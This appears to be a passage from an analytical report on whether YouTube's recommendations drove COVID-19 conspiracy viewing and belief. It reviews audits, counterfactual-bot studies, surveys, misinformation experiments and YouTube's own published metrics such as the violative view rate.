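People can reach a conspiracy video without YouTube's algorithm if others post links to it elsewhere. Knuutila and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute studied COVID-19 videos that YouTube had removed for misinformation. They found in 2020 that the most popular ones had often appeared on several social media sites and that people frequently came to YouTube from Facebook. But their evidence can't show how much of the audience was due to each site, because someone who finds a video through a YouTube recommendation may then share it on Facebook.

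Researchers at three Canadian universities also examined the videos that YouTube listed as related to those linked on Facebook. They collected 8,549 posts from June 2020 that mentioned vaccines and linked to a YouTube video, and kept those with at least ten reactions, comments or shares. By early July, 54 of the 931 linked videos were no longer available. From the rest, they kept 539 English videos about vaccines and used the related-videos API to collect up to 50 suggestions for each.

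People on Facebook had mostly shared videos against vaccines. Among the 484 seed videos that led to other vaccine videos, 57% were anti-vaccine and 29% pro-vaccine. Of the 56 most popular Facebook pages and groups, 37 opposed vaccines and eight supported them. After the team added YouTube's suggestions, pro-vaccine videos outnumbered anti-vaccine ones by nearly two to one in the combined network of 2,260 vaccine videos. The API's suggestions were therefore more favorable to vaccines than the links that had brought people to the site, as the conduit view would predict.

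But YouTube also connected some of the worst videos to one another. One cluster in the network was 60% anti-vaccine and consisted mainly of videos about Bill Gates. Many were interviews edited to suggest that he planned to microchip or kill people through vaccination. Another cluster, of 240 videos, formed around "Plandemic". About half were anti-vaccine and 40% were pro-vaccine, including a popular debunking by a doctor on YouTube. Someone who came from Facebook to watch a Gates conspiracy video could therefore have found more of them in YouTube's suggestions, while someone who came for "Plandemic" had a reasonable chance of finding a rebuttal.

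The team was too confident in concluding that the average viewer was unlikely to fall into a rabbit hole of anti-vaccine videos. It based this partly on its model, which showed no significant tendency for videos with the same position to link to each other. But the model put the odds of a link about 2.6 times higher for two videos with the same position, with a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. An estimate that large and that close to the threshold leaves the question open. The network also omits most of what a visitor would have been offered, because only about 16% of the videos in the API's lists mentioned vaccines.

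### When YouTube cut the recommendations

YouTube's demotion of borderline videos in January 2019 can be used to test the two views. Sharing of conspiracy videos outside YouTube should have fallen afterwards if recommendations supplied much of their audience, but changed little if people found them mainly through friends and other websites.

Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, counted links to YouTube on Twitter and on the discussion site Reddit from October 2018 to May 2019, about four months on either side of the announcement. They found about eight million. For each group of videos, they fitted the equation

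ln(*v*ₜ + 1) = β₁ ln(*V*ₜ + 1) + β₂ ln(*v*ₜ₋₁ + 1) + β₃*T* + β₄*d*

Here *v*ₜ is the number of links to the group on day *t*, *V*ₜ is the number of links to all YouTube videos that day, *T* is 0 before the announcement and 1 after it, and *d* is the number of days since. β₃ measures a sudden jump after the announcement, and β₄ measures a gradual change. The team expected a gradual change because YouTube had said it would introduce the demotion in stages.

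| Group of videos | Share of YouTube links, Twitter | Share of YouTube links, Reddit | Result of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,752 conspiracy videos found by Faddoul and colleagues | down 21% | down 41% | gradual fall on both, about 0.7% a day |
| All videos from 80 conspiracy channels | up 29% | up 5% | jump of about 16% on Reddit, no significant change on Twitter |
| Politically extreme "alternative" channels | down 5% | down 19% | gradual fall on both, about 0.3% a day |
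| Mainstream news channels | up 46% | up 19% | gradual rise on both, and a jump on Reddit |

A fall of 0.7% a day compounds to nearly 60% by the end of May. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence here for the driver view, because it suggests that YouTube's recommendations had been leading people to share videos outside the site.

The way the team chose the videos weakens that conclusion. Faddoul and colleagues had collected only videos that YouTube recommended often. Once YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos, fewer new ones could enter the collection, and people usually share old videos less as time passes. Links to the collection could therefore have fallen even if people were sharing new conspiracy videos as much as ever. The 80 channels avoid this problem because the team included all their videos. Links to those videos rose. But the team could include only channels still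 active when it collected the data, so it missed any that YouTube had closed.

Buntain and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise. The channels may have started making milder videos that escaped the demotion, or YouTube may have filled the empty places in its lists with other videos from the same channels. If the second is right, demoting a channel's worst videos could promote the rest. Outsiders can't test this explanation without knowing which videos YouTube demoted.

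When YouTube removed the original "Plandemic" video in early May 2020, it already had an audience on other sites. Tweets linking to the original stopped, but people kept linking to new copies for the rest of the month, and some switched to BitChute, a video site with looser rules. Buntain and colleagues suggest that demoting the video might have avoided this. Demotion might also have left the original online for the many people who already had the link, and nobody can compare the two outcomes for a single video.

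### How people reached far-right videos

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, looked at the pages people had visited just before watching a video. The market research company Nielsen had recorded the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans who used YouTube between January 2016 and December 2019, including over 21 million video views. The team labelled 974 political channels and classified every video by its channel.

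| Page visited just before the video | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 40.1% | 32.0% | 37.7% | 35.8% |
| YouTube home page | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 7.9% |
| Search | 10.5% | 13.8% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| YouTube channel page | 2.7% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Another website | 33.7% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 41.3% |
| Other | 2.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The team stressed that people were roughly twice as likely to reach a far-right video from somewhere other than a previous video. But YouTube also recommends videos on its home page. Adding views from the home page to the first row raises the share of far-right views that could have started from a recommendation to about 44%. That is still below the 51% for left-wing videos, so there is no sign that recommendations played an unusually large part in far-right viewing.

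These shares are rough and could be wrong in either direction. Someone who goes from one video to the next may have followed a playlist or a link in a description. A person reading a news site while YouTube plays in another tab may appear to have come from that site, so the team warned that it had probably overstated arrivals from other websites and understated those from other videos.

The team also checked whether people moved towards far-right videos as they kept watching. Long sessions did not contain more far-right videos than short ones, and within sessions of at least 20 videos the far-right ones came slightly earlier on average. Both findings contradict the idea of a rabbit hole that works within a single session, but they are weaker evidence about one that works over months. In 80% of sessions people watched only one video, so the up-next list had little opportunity to influence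 them.

The browsing habits of people who mainly watched far-right channels support the conduit view more directly. They were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, so their taste for the material extended beyond YouTube. YouTube may still have strengthened that taste. Far-right videos' share of all watch time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019 while the number of regular viewers fell slightly, so the remaining viewers were watching more. That could reflect a stronger taste, better suggestions or both.

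### Bots that copy a real viewer

A browsing record shows what people watched but not what they would have watched if they had left every choice to the algorithm. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used simulated viewers to estimate this. They chose 125 viewing histories, each a sequence of 120 videos, from a newer Nielsen panel of 87,988 Americans recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. In 32 of the histories the news was almost all centrist, and the other 93 contained low, medium or high amounts of far-right material. Such far-right histories made up only about 1% of those available, so the team deliberately oversampled them.

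For each sequence, four accounts with no history watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the 60 videos the real person had watched next. The other three followed recommendations instead. One always took the top up-next suggestion, one picked at random from the first 30 suggestions beside the video, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the home page. To allow for random variation in the lists, the team ran the experiment an average of 2.6 times per sequence, for a total of 1,304 runs of 120 videos each.

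The team scored each video by its channel's politics, with 0 for the centre and positive numbers for the right. The standard deviation across channels was 0.08, and channels above 0.16 counted as far right. If the algorithm pushed people beyond their own tastes, the three accounts that followed its recommendations should have scored higher than the account that copied the person's viewing.

They scored lower. The person's score minus the bot's score was positive under all three rules, as the main estimates show.

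| Rule the bot followed | Estimated gap | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Top up-next suggestion | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random choice from the up-next list | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random choice from the home page | 0.047 | 0.59 |

These are starting values that the model adjusts for each viewer's history. Each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003, so the gap would be about one standard deviation wider for someone who had watched 30 of them. For centrist viewers the differences were small. In the up-next results, the top suggestion was milder than those below it, so a viewer who scrolls down the list sees more partisan videos than one who leaves autoplay on.

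The bots also help explain an earlier finding from the 2016 to 2019 panel. People who watched four far-right videos in one session went on to watch about 31 seconds more far-right material a day than similar people who had not. Either their tastes had changed or the algorithm had recommended too many similar videos in response. After a burst of far-right videos, the bots that followed recommendations again watched milder material than the real viewers did, which suggests that the viewers' tastes had changed.

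In a second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist viewer's. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the up-next list looked like a centrist's, however long the far-right history had been. The home page adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. Someone who watches three videos a week would take ten weeks to watch 30.

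### What the bots leave out

Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe the gap between the person's viewing and the bot's as the person's preference. But the people in the panel were using the ordinary site, so recommendations must have influenced some of their viewing, and the gap cannot reflect preference alone.

Suppose a viewer gets 20 suggestions on every page, two of them far-right, and always clicks on one of those two. The viewer's history is then entirely far-right, while a bot that picks at random watches 10% far-right videos. In the experiment, the 90-point difference would be attributed to the viewer's preference. But if the same viewer had to rely on search and links instead of recommendations, perhaps only 30% of the videos would be far-right. The recommender would then have raised the share from 30% to 100%, even though the comparison with the bot would make its suggestions look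 moderate.

The bot experiments therefore answer one part of the driver claim well, by showing that in 2023 the algorithm on its own did not move people with far-right histories further right. They can't show what those people would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing. Only YouTube could run the ideal test, which would hide recommendations from a random group of real users and record what they watched.

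### From politics to COVID-19

Both studies by Hosseinmardi and colleagues concern politics, and neither covers 2020, since the browsing panel ended in December 2019 and the bots ran in early 2023. Applying their results to COVID-19 conspiracy theories requires assuming that YouTube treated those theories much as it treated far-right videos. From April 2020 YouTube treated the theories more harshly, so the conclusion that it acted as a conduit probably holds for the later part of the pandemic. Nobody knows how well YouTube's demotion caught such new theories in the weeks before April 2020.

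Applying these findings to COVID-19 videos also assumes a similar audience. The far-right viewers were few, and the websites they read showed that their tastes were settled. In January 2020 nobody had a history of watching coronavirus videos, and the polls on microchips suggest a much broader audience. A frightened person who had never watched a conspiracy video is closer to the centrist viewers in the bot experiment. It is mildly reassuring that following recommendations made little difference to those viewers in either direction.

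The political score might also have missed a move towards conspiracy videos, because a politically neutral channel can post them. The team got similar results when it repeated the analysis with a score for how strongly channels present themselves as anti-establishment. That score is probably closer to conspiracy belief than a left-right scale is, but it still rates channels rather than individual videos.

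### What ranking teaches creators

All the tests so far take the supply of videos as given. A bot and a real person choose from the same catalogue, so comparing them can't reveal any effect the algorithm had on what creators put in it. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November, argues that this effect is serious. On this account, ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn what spreads, and over time the material available to everyone changes, including for people who never follow a recommendation.

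Munger and Phillips would accept part of this, because supply responds to demand in their account too. *The YouTube Apparatus* (Munger, 2024) treats the technology for measuring audiences as the key mechanism. Creators see their likes and views and adapt to them. They can't fully tell which views came from people who wanted the video and which came because YouTube recommended it, so the algorithm influences what they take for demand. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) likewise treats extremism as the product of both what people watch and what platforms give creators an incentive to make.

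How much demotion discourages COVID-19 conspiracy videos depends on where their audience comes from, which outsiders have been unable to measure. A hypothetical creator gets 10,000 views on each of her ordinary health videos and 40,000 on one that blames 5G for the virus. If half of those 40,000 views come from recommendations and YouTube stops recommending the video, it still gets 20,000 from subscribers, searches and Facebook. That is twice as many as her ordinary videos get, so she has a reason to make another. If recommendations had supplied 35,000 of the views, the video would be left with 5,000, and she would no longer have that reason.

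There is little direct evidence for the supply effect on COVID-19. Creators adapting to the 2019 demotion could explain why sharing of videos from conspiracy channels rose afterwards, and why Faddoul and colleagues recorded a rebound in conspiracy recommendations, but both have other explanations. A proper test would compare creators' uploads before and after a ranking change with those of similar creators whom the change did not affect, and would include videos that YouTube has since deleted.

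## Whether the recommendations changed beliefs

Audits record what YouTube recommends but don't measure what viewers come to believe. To study belief, researchers survey people about what they watch and think, or run experiments that show different material to randomly assigned groups. In Britain in spring 2020, people who relied on YouTube for information about the coronavirus were much more likely to believe conspiracy theories about it, but the surveys can't show which came first. Experiments found that false claims can make people less willing to be vaccinated, usually by a small amount. In another experiment, changing the recommendations on a copy of YouTube hardly changed opinions, but the videos were about gun control and the minimum wage, not COVID-19.

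### Who relied on YouTube

*Health-protective behaviour, social media usage and conspiracy belief* (Allington, Duffy and colleagues, 2020) reported three online surveys of UK residents. One surveyed 949 volunteers, and the other two used quotas to match the population.

| Survey, 2020 | People | Measure of social media use | Chance that the believer used it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 April | 2,250 | How often they checked it for COVID-19 news | 60% |
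| 3–7 April | 949 | Preference for it over newspapers and television | 57% |
| 20–22 May | 2,254 | How much they had learned about COVID-19 from four platforms | 64% |

The last column compares a randomly chosen believer in at least one conspiracy theory with a randomly chosen non-believer. Ties count as half, so 50% would mean no link. Each percentage equals *U* / (*n*₁ × *n*₂), where *U* is the published test statistic and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. Even at 64%, the two groups overlap a lot.

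The team counted the belief that the virus was probably created in a laboratory as a conspiracy belief, and 30% of people held it in May. The link with social media was stronger for the 5G theory and for doubts that the virus existed. Of the four platforms in the May survey (YouTube, Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter), YouTube had the strongest association with conspiracy beliefs and with not following protective measures. Believers were also less likely to follow all the measures, with an odds ratio of 0.37 in May, according to *Systematic review on the association of COVID-19-related conspiracy belief with infection-preventive behavior*. If 80% of non-believers followed them all, that ratio would mean about 60% of believers did.

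King's College London's accompanying report, *Covid conspiracies and confusions* (2020), compares the 8% of people who linked the symptoms to 5G with the 79% who rejected the idea. Of those who believed it, 60% got a fair amount or a great deal of their coronavirus information from YouTube, versus 14% of those who rejected it. The group of believers had only about 140 people, so the 60% figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

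Of every 1,000 people surveyed, about 80 believed the 5G theory, and 48 of those relied on YouTube. About 790 rejected it, and 111 of those relied on YouTube. So among people with an opinion, about 30% of those who relied on YouTube believed the theory and about 70% rejected it. About 5% of everyone else with an opinion believed it.

Age explains part of the gap. Among people aged 16 to 24, 22% believed the 5G theory and 45% relied on YouTube. Among those aged 55 to 75, the figures were 2% and 5%. If belief and YouTube use were unrelated within each age group, about a third of believers and a fifth of other people would still have relied on YouTube. The observed gap of 60% to 14% is much wider, so something besides age connects the two. Allington and colleagues controlled for age and gender in their regressions, but those predicted protective behaviour, not belief.

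### Three explanations for the same link

Bobby Duffy, one of the researchers, told Press Gazette that "these sort of associations cannot prove" that misinformation on social media causes conspiracy beliefs (*Infodemic survey reveals people who get news from Facebook and YouTube*). Videos may have persuaded the 48 people in every 1,000 who believed the 5G theory and relied on YouTube. Or these people may have already believed the theory and gone to YouTube to hear more about it. Or a general distrust of authorities may have led them both to the theory and away from the established media, in which case the videos did not change their beliefs.

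The May survey gives some reason to doubt that YouTube's algorithm was the main cause. People who relied on friends and family for information were also more likely to hold conspiracy beliefs (60% on the table's scale). WhatsApp use had a similar association with most of the beliefs, although people there mainly message people they know. Among those who believed the 5G theory, 71% still got much of their information from television and radio.

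Most earlier studies could not establish whether social media caused conspiracy beliefs, according to PsyPost's *New research upends the conventional wisdom about social media's influence* (2023). The political scientist Joseph Uscinski and his colleagues found that social media use was associated with these beliefs mainly among people who already had a general tendency to see plots behind events. This is consistent with viewers seeking out conspiracy videos, but also with the videos persuading only receptive viewers.

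Following the same people over time helps, because a belief held before watching can't be the result of watching. In *Patterns of Media Use, Strength of Belief in COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories*, Romer and Jamieson (2021) surveyed the same 840 Americans in March and July 2020. They asked about three theories: that drug companies had created the virus, that China had made it as a weapon, and that US health officials were exaggerating the danger to hurt President Trump. Among people with the same beliefs in March, those who used social media more believed the theories slightly more strongly in July.

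This effect was 0.072 standard deviations of belief for each standard deviation of social media use, or about 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Average belief across the sample rose by 0.15 points in the same months. The effect for conservative outlets such as Fox News was more than twice as large (0.159 standard deviations). One question covered Facebook, Twitter and YouTube together, so the survey can't isolate YouTube. None of the three theories involved 5G or microchips. Romer and Jamieson controlled for education, politics and other characteristics, but declined to make a strong causal claim because something they had not measured might have driven the change.

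Romer and Jamieson's later study, *Conspiratorial thinking as a precursor to opposition to COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), supports the view that many believers were receptive from the start. In 2019, before the pandemic, they had asked a panel of 1,243 Americans about older theories, such as the claim that fluoride in drinking water is a way to dump chemical waste. Agreement with these theories correlated at 0.67 with belief in vaccine misinformation in 2021, including the story about Bill Gates and microchips. Pandemic videos cannot have caused beliefs that people held in 2019. Older YouTube videos might have, but the study gives no information on that.

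Conspiracy beliefs also seem fairly stable. *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories*, based on monthly surveys of Australians and New Zealanders from March to September 2021, concluded that people do change these beliefs, but not often. The sample shrank from 498 people to 331, and people whose views were changing may have been more likely to drop out. Most people had also heard the main theories by 2021, and opinions may have been easier to change in early 2020, when the theories were new.

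### Experiments with false claims

An experiment can separate persuasion from the other two explanations because it randomly assigns who sees the false claims. In September 2020, Sahil Loomba and colleagues surveyed 8,000 people in Britain and the United States about a future COVID-19 vaccine. In each country, they showed 3,000 people misinformation that had circulated on social media that summer and showed 1,000 others accurate information. As Dunning reports in *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*, 54.1% of the British participants said beforehand that they would definitely accept a vaccine, and seeing misinformation lowered that figure by 6.2 percentage points. Among the American participants, the figure was 42.5% beforehand, and misinformation lowered it by 6.4 points.

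That is about one in nine of the people who had been willing in Britain and one in seven in the United States, after five posts. But some of them may have moved only from "definitely" to "probably". The experiment also showed the posts to everyone in the group, while people on YouTube can ignore a video they don't like. Heidi Larson, who led the study, said the experiment "can't replicate a real-world social media platform environment".

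Other experiments found smaller effects. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which seeing one true or false item about vaccination did not significantly change participants' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023), which tested 10,600 people, misinformation made beliefs less accurate by 0.09 points on a four-point scale, while a factual correction made them more accurate by 0.16. Neither detectably changed whether people intended to be vaccinated.

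The larger effect in Loomba's study may be due to the number of posts, or to participants judging a vaccine that did not yet exist. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, reviewed such experiments and concluded that the average effect on intentions is small. These experiments all measured how false claims affected people who saw them, but none tested whether a recommendation algorithm would change beliefs by deciding what people see.

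### Changing the recommendations

Naijia Liu and colleagues ran that test in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose from four recommendations, up to four times. For one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while the other group got two from each side. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before watching and immediately after, and the team combined their answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

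The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Compared with people shown balanced recommendations, liberals chose a share of liberal videos that was 6 percentage points larger, and conservatives chose one that was 12 points smaller. On a 0-to-1 scale of opinion, the largest statistically significant effects were 0.03 for conservatives and 0.05 for moderates who started from a conservative video, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving one step on every five-point question. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments were large enough to detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04.

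The two groups' viewing differed only slightly, however. Nobody chose more than four videos, so the 12-point gap amounts to about half a video per person. A change that small in a 23-minute session would have to be very persuasive to shift opinions. The fourth experiment avoided this problem by showing 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage, which either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The growing extremity had no detectable effect. Moderates did respond to whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, so the test could detect persuasion.

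The choice of topics limits what the results can show about the pandemic. Liu and colleagues considered vaccine scepticism but rejected it because showing people such videos raised serious ethical problems. They chose gun control partly because conspiracy theories about school shootings are among the best-known examples of rabbit holes. But most Americans have long-held views on guns, while in January 2020 hardly anyone had an opinion on whether 5G caused COVID-19. The team suggested that effects might be larger on less familiar issues.

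However, at a reviewer's suggestion, the team also ran an exploratory reanalysis in the same paper of only the questions about how people understood the issue. The answers were consistent with an effect of the algorithm on conservatives' understanding of the minimum wage, so the team asked participants in the fourth experiment whether they had learned anything. Almost 90% said yes, but the type of sequence made no detectable difference to how much they reported learning. People might still form opinions months later from what they learned, which a survey taken immediately after viewing would miss.

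Some effects are too rare for an experiment of this size to detect. Suppose that slanted recommendations turned one viewer in 500 into a believer in the 5G theory, and that 8% of people believed it already. With 4,500 people in each group, there would be about 369 believers in the group shown slanted recommendations and 360 in the other, and chance alone often produces a gap of 25 or more. Among 10 million viewers, the same effect would create 20,000 new believers. That could matter a great deal for a theory that led people to burn phone masts, because even a small number of arsonists can do serious damage.

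Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, which lasted longer than a single session. Nudges increased the users' consumption of balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Exposure times effect

A video that persuades many of its viewers does little harm if almost nobody watches it. The simplest way to combine the two is

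impact = number of people exposed × average effect per exposure

If a million people watch a video that dissuades 2% of them from getting vaccinated, the impact is 20,000 people. A milder video that dissuades only 0.2% has the same impact if ten million watch it. To compare kinds of content, a researcher adds up the impact of the videos within each kind.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, applied this approach to links that Americans saw on Facebook from January to March 2021. In experiments with 18,725 participants in total, they measured how headlines from 130 vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility. The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 links and weighted each link's predicted effect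 by its number of views.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, or 0.3%. In the experiments, false claims about the vaccine, such as the microchip story, lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 points. If each of those 8.7 million views had that effect, the average across Facebook's 233 million US users would be about 0.06 points, close to the team's estimate of 0.05. The team's estimate for unflagged stories that implied vaccines were dangerous was 2.28 points, 46 times as much.

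One unflagged story, in the Chicago Tribune, reported that US health officials were investigating the death of a healthy doctor two weeks after vaccination. More than 50 million people saw it. The story would have matched the combined impact of all the flagged links if it lowered vaccination intentions by only about a quarter of a point per viewer.

Walsh, in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, quotes Allen's estimate that about 3 million more people could have been vaccinated without the vaccine-sceptical stories. A drop of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million users would be about 5.3 million people, so the lower figure probably allows for people who got vaccinated despite their doubts. Both numbers are rough, because the researchers measured intentions just after people read a headline and had to assume how the effects of many headlines add up. The estimate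 also covers only links, so it leaves out any effect of videos that people uploaded directly to Facebook.

Flagged falsehoods had a small impact partly because Facebook often took them down quickly, before many people saw them. Without removals, more people would have seen them and their impact would have been larger. Estimates of how much larger can depend mostly on the effect assumed for each exposure. *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation* (2025) simulates a worst case in which people become misinformed after seeing one piece of low-credibility content, and compares it with a population that strongly resists misinformation. The gap between the two results shows how much that assumption matters, and real people probably fall somewhere in between.

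### What a count of conspiracy videos misses

An audit that counts only outright conspiracy videos measures exposure to them, but not their effect on viewers or the effect of any other videos. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommended videos that people watch, five are about vaccine microchips, and each lowers viewers' vaccination intentions by 1.5 points. Another 60 are accurate but alarming reports of deaths after vaccination, and each lowers intentions by 0.3 points. The microchip videos contribute 7.5 points to the total reduction, and the alarming reports contribute 18. If YouTube stopped recommending the microchip videos and recommended 30 more alarming reports instead, the audit would find that the share of conspiracy videos fell from 0.5% to zero, even though the total reduction rose from 25.5 points to 27.

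Borderline videos such as John Campbell's on excess deaths could therefore matter more than the rarer videos that meet a strict definition. Nobody has measured the effect per view of either kind on YouTube. Researchers could measure it by showing videos from saved recommendation lists to randomly chosen groups, as Allen and colleagues did with headlines, and then multiplying the effect by the number of real viewers.

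Which videos to count depends on the harm being studied. A true report of a death may lead someone to refuse a vaccine without making them believe in a plot, so it belongs in an estimate of vaccine refusal but not in one of conspiracy belief. Videos promoting the 5G and microchip theories are the right ones to start with when testing the claim that YouTube spread belief in those theories. Even then, an audit that finds them in 2% of recommendations only partly measures exposure, because it doesn't record how many people watched them.

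## YouTube's own figures, and what outsiders may see

YouTube can count how many people watched each video and how they reached it, which no audit can do, but it has published only a few totals. These suggest that Americans spent far less time on recommended borderline videos after YouTube began demoting them in 2019. None of the totals separates COVID-19 conspiracy theories from other material, and outsiders can't recalculate them. European law now lets researchers request the underlying records, but regulators had not approved any requests by mid-September 2026.

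### The cuts of 50% and 70%

YouTube wrote in its June 2019 post *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* that the watch time borderline videos got from recommendations had dropped by over 50% in the United States. Nieman Lab, a journalism site, quoted the same sentence with "the number of views" in place of watch time. Views can fall without watch time falling, for example if people click on half as many of these videos but watch each one for twice as long.

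In December 2019 YouTube reported a bigger drop of 70%. It compared the 28-day average from 17 September to 14 October with the level in January, when the demotion began. It counted only "non-subscribed" recommendations, those for channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. The June figure had no such limit, so part of the apparent progress from 50% to 70% may come from the narrower measure.

A Washington Post story, which the South China Morning Post also ran, described the 70% as a cut in the time US viewers spent on borderline videos, which was more than YouTube had claimed. The hypothetical figures below show how much the two claims can differ.

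| Hours of borderline viewing a day, by route | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations, not subscribed to the channel | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Recommendations, subscribed to the channel | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Searches and links from other sites | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 16,000 |

The first row falls by 70%, but total viewing falls by only 20%, because some viewers subscribed and kept watching. YouTube didn't give the hours for any route, as the Post pointed out, so outsiders can't tell whether the real figures look like this.

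The 70% figure also predates the pandemic and covers only the United States. In December 2019 YouTube had only begun to extend the demotion to Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain. Faddoul and colleagues, whose crawl is the closest thing to an outside check, recorded a fall of about the same size by June 2019, then a partial rebound up to February 2020. Most of that rebound came after YouTube's 28-day period had ended. The figure also covers only videos that YouTube's software classed as borderline, so a conspiracy video that the software missed would not have counted in either period.

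In 2017 YouTube limited recommendations, comments and sharing for supremacist videos, and their views from all sources fell by 80% on average. The videos must have depended heavily on YouTube's own features for their audience. But the figure can't show how much of the fall came from recommendations, because the limits on sharing would also have cut visits from other sites.

### Shares below 1%

YouTube has used "less than 1%" for at least three different things. In January 2019 it said the demotion would apply to under 1% of the content on the site, a share of videos. In December 2019 it said borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched, and that meditation videos had more daily watch time. In his 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow wrote that consumption of borderline content from recommendations was "significantly below 1%", but he didn't say of what. If he meant 1%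 of all viewing, and recommendations produce 70% of viewing, borderline content could make up as much as 1.4% of recommended viewing.

Goodrow also said YouTube aimed to keep views of borderline content from recommendations below 0.5% of all views on the site. In its one-page summary, YouTube applied the 0.5% only to non-subscribed recommendations and did not say what it was a percentage of. Both figures are targets rather than measurements, and YouTube warns in the summary that consumption of this material might go up and down.

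Even 0.5% can be a lot of viewing. If people watch one billion hours of video a day and 0.5% of that is recommended borderline content, that content gets five million hours a day, or 20 million viewings of 15 minutes each. If coronavirus videos take up 30 million of the billion hours, and 1.5 million of the five million borderline hours are about the virus, then borderline coronavirus videos make up only 0.15% of all viewing but 5% of coronavirus viewing. More viewing of music, sport or cooking would lower the site-wide share without improving the coronavirus videos.

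Goodrow also wrote that borderline content was by then getting most of its views from sources other than recommendations to non-subscribers. This less noticed sentence is the closest his post comes to explaining where the audience came from. It supports the conduit view, but "most" could mean 51% or 95%, and the other sources include recommendations to subscribers. It also describes the site after two years of demotion, so it can't show what share of views came from recommendations before then, or for a theory too new for the software to recognise.

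### The violative view rate

Since 2021 YouTube has published a violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020 and reported that it had fallen by over 70% since the same quarter of 2017.

Google commissioned a review of the method from a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, explains that YouTube samples about 4,000 views a day and has trained reviewers check the videos. A classifier first sorts the views into groups by how likely the video is to break a rule, and reviewers check a larger fraction of the risky groups. YouTube then weights each group by its real size:

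*V* = Σ *W* × *v*

*W* is a group's share of all views, and *v* is the share of its sampled views that went to rule-breaking videos. If a low-risk group has 80% of views and a *v* of 0.1%, and a riskier group has 20% of views and a *v* of 0.5%, then *V* is 0.08% + 0.10%, or 0.18%. Sampling this way gives a more precise result than picking the same number of views at random.

Barnett lists rates between 0.17% and 0.20% for the five quarters from the start of 2020, with margins of error of 0.015 percentage points or less. Google (2022) reports a lower rate of 0.10% to 0.11% for July to September 2022.

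The violative view rate's main defect for this subject is that it leaves out borderline videos, which by definition don't break the rules. A 5G video that YouTube allowed in March 2020 didn't add to the rate, however many people watched it. The rate also combines every kind of violation except spam, including violence and hate speech, and doesn't separate out views that came from recommendations. It counts views of any length, so someone who left the Icke interview after two seconds counts as much as someone who watched all of it.

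A rule change can also move the rate when viewing stays the same. YouTube warned that the rate may rise temporarily after a new ban, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that stricter rules on online gambling raised it slightly in early 2025. Retiring the COVID-19 rules would have lowered it, because videos that broke them no longer count.

Barnett judged the method statistically sound, but he had no access to the underlying data or code and did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. The published margin of error covers only random sampling error. If reviewers failed to recognise half of the rule-breaking videos, perhaps because the speakers used coded phrases for the vaccine, a measured rate of 0.18% would mean a true rate of 0.36%, far outside the margin. Outsiders can't redo the check because YouTube doesn't publish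 the sample.

### The number of videos removed

YouTube had removed over 200,000 COVID-19 videos by October 2020, but that count doesn't measure how many people had already watched them. The company made the same argument when it introduced the violative view rate, saying that a video that stays up for a day and gets 100 views matters less than one that gets thousands in a few hours. It also said that it removed 75% of rule-breaking videos before they had ten views. About 65,000 people watched Icke live, more than the combined viewers of 6,500 such videos.

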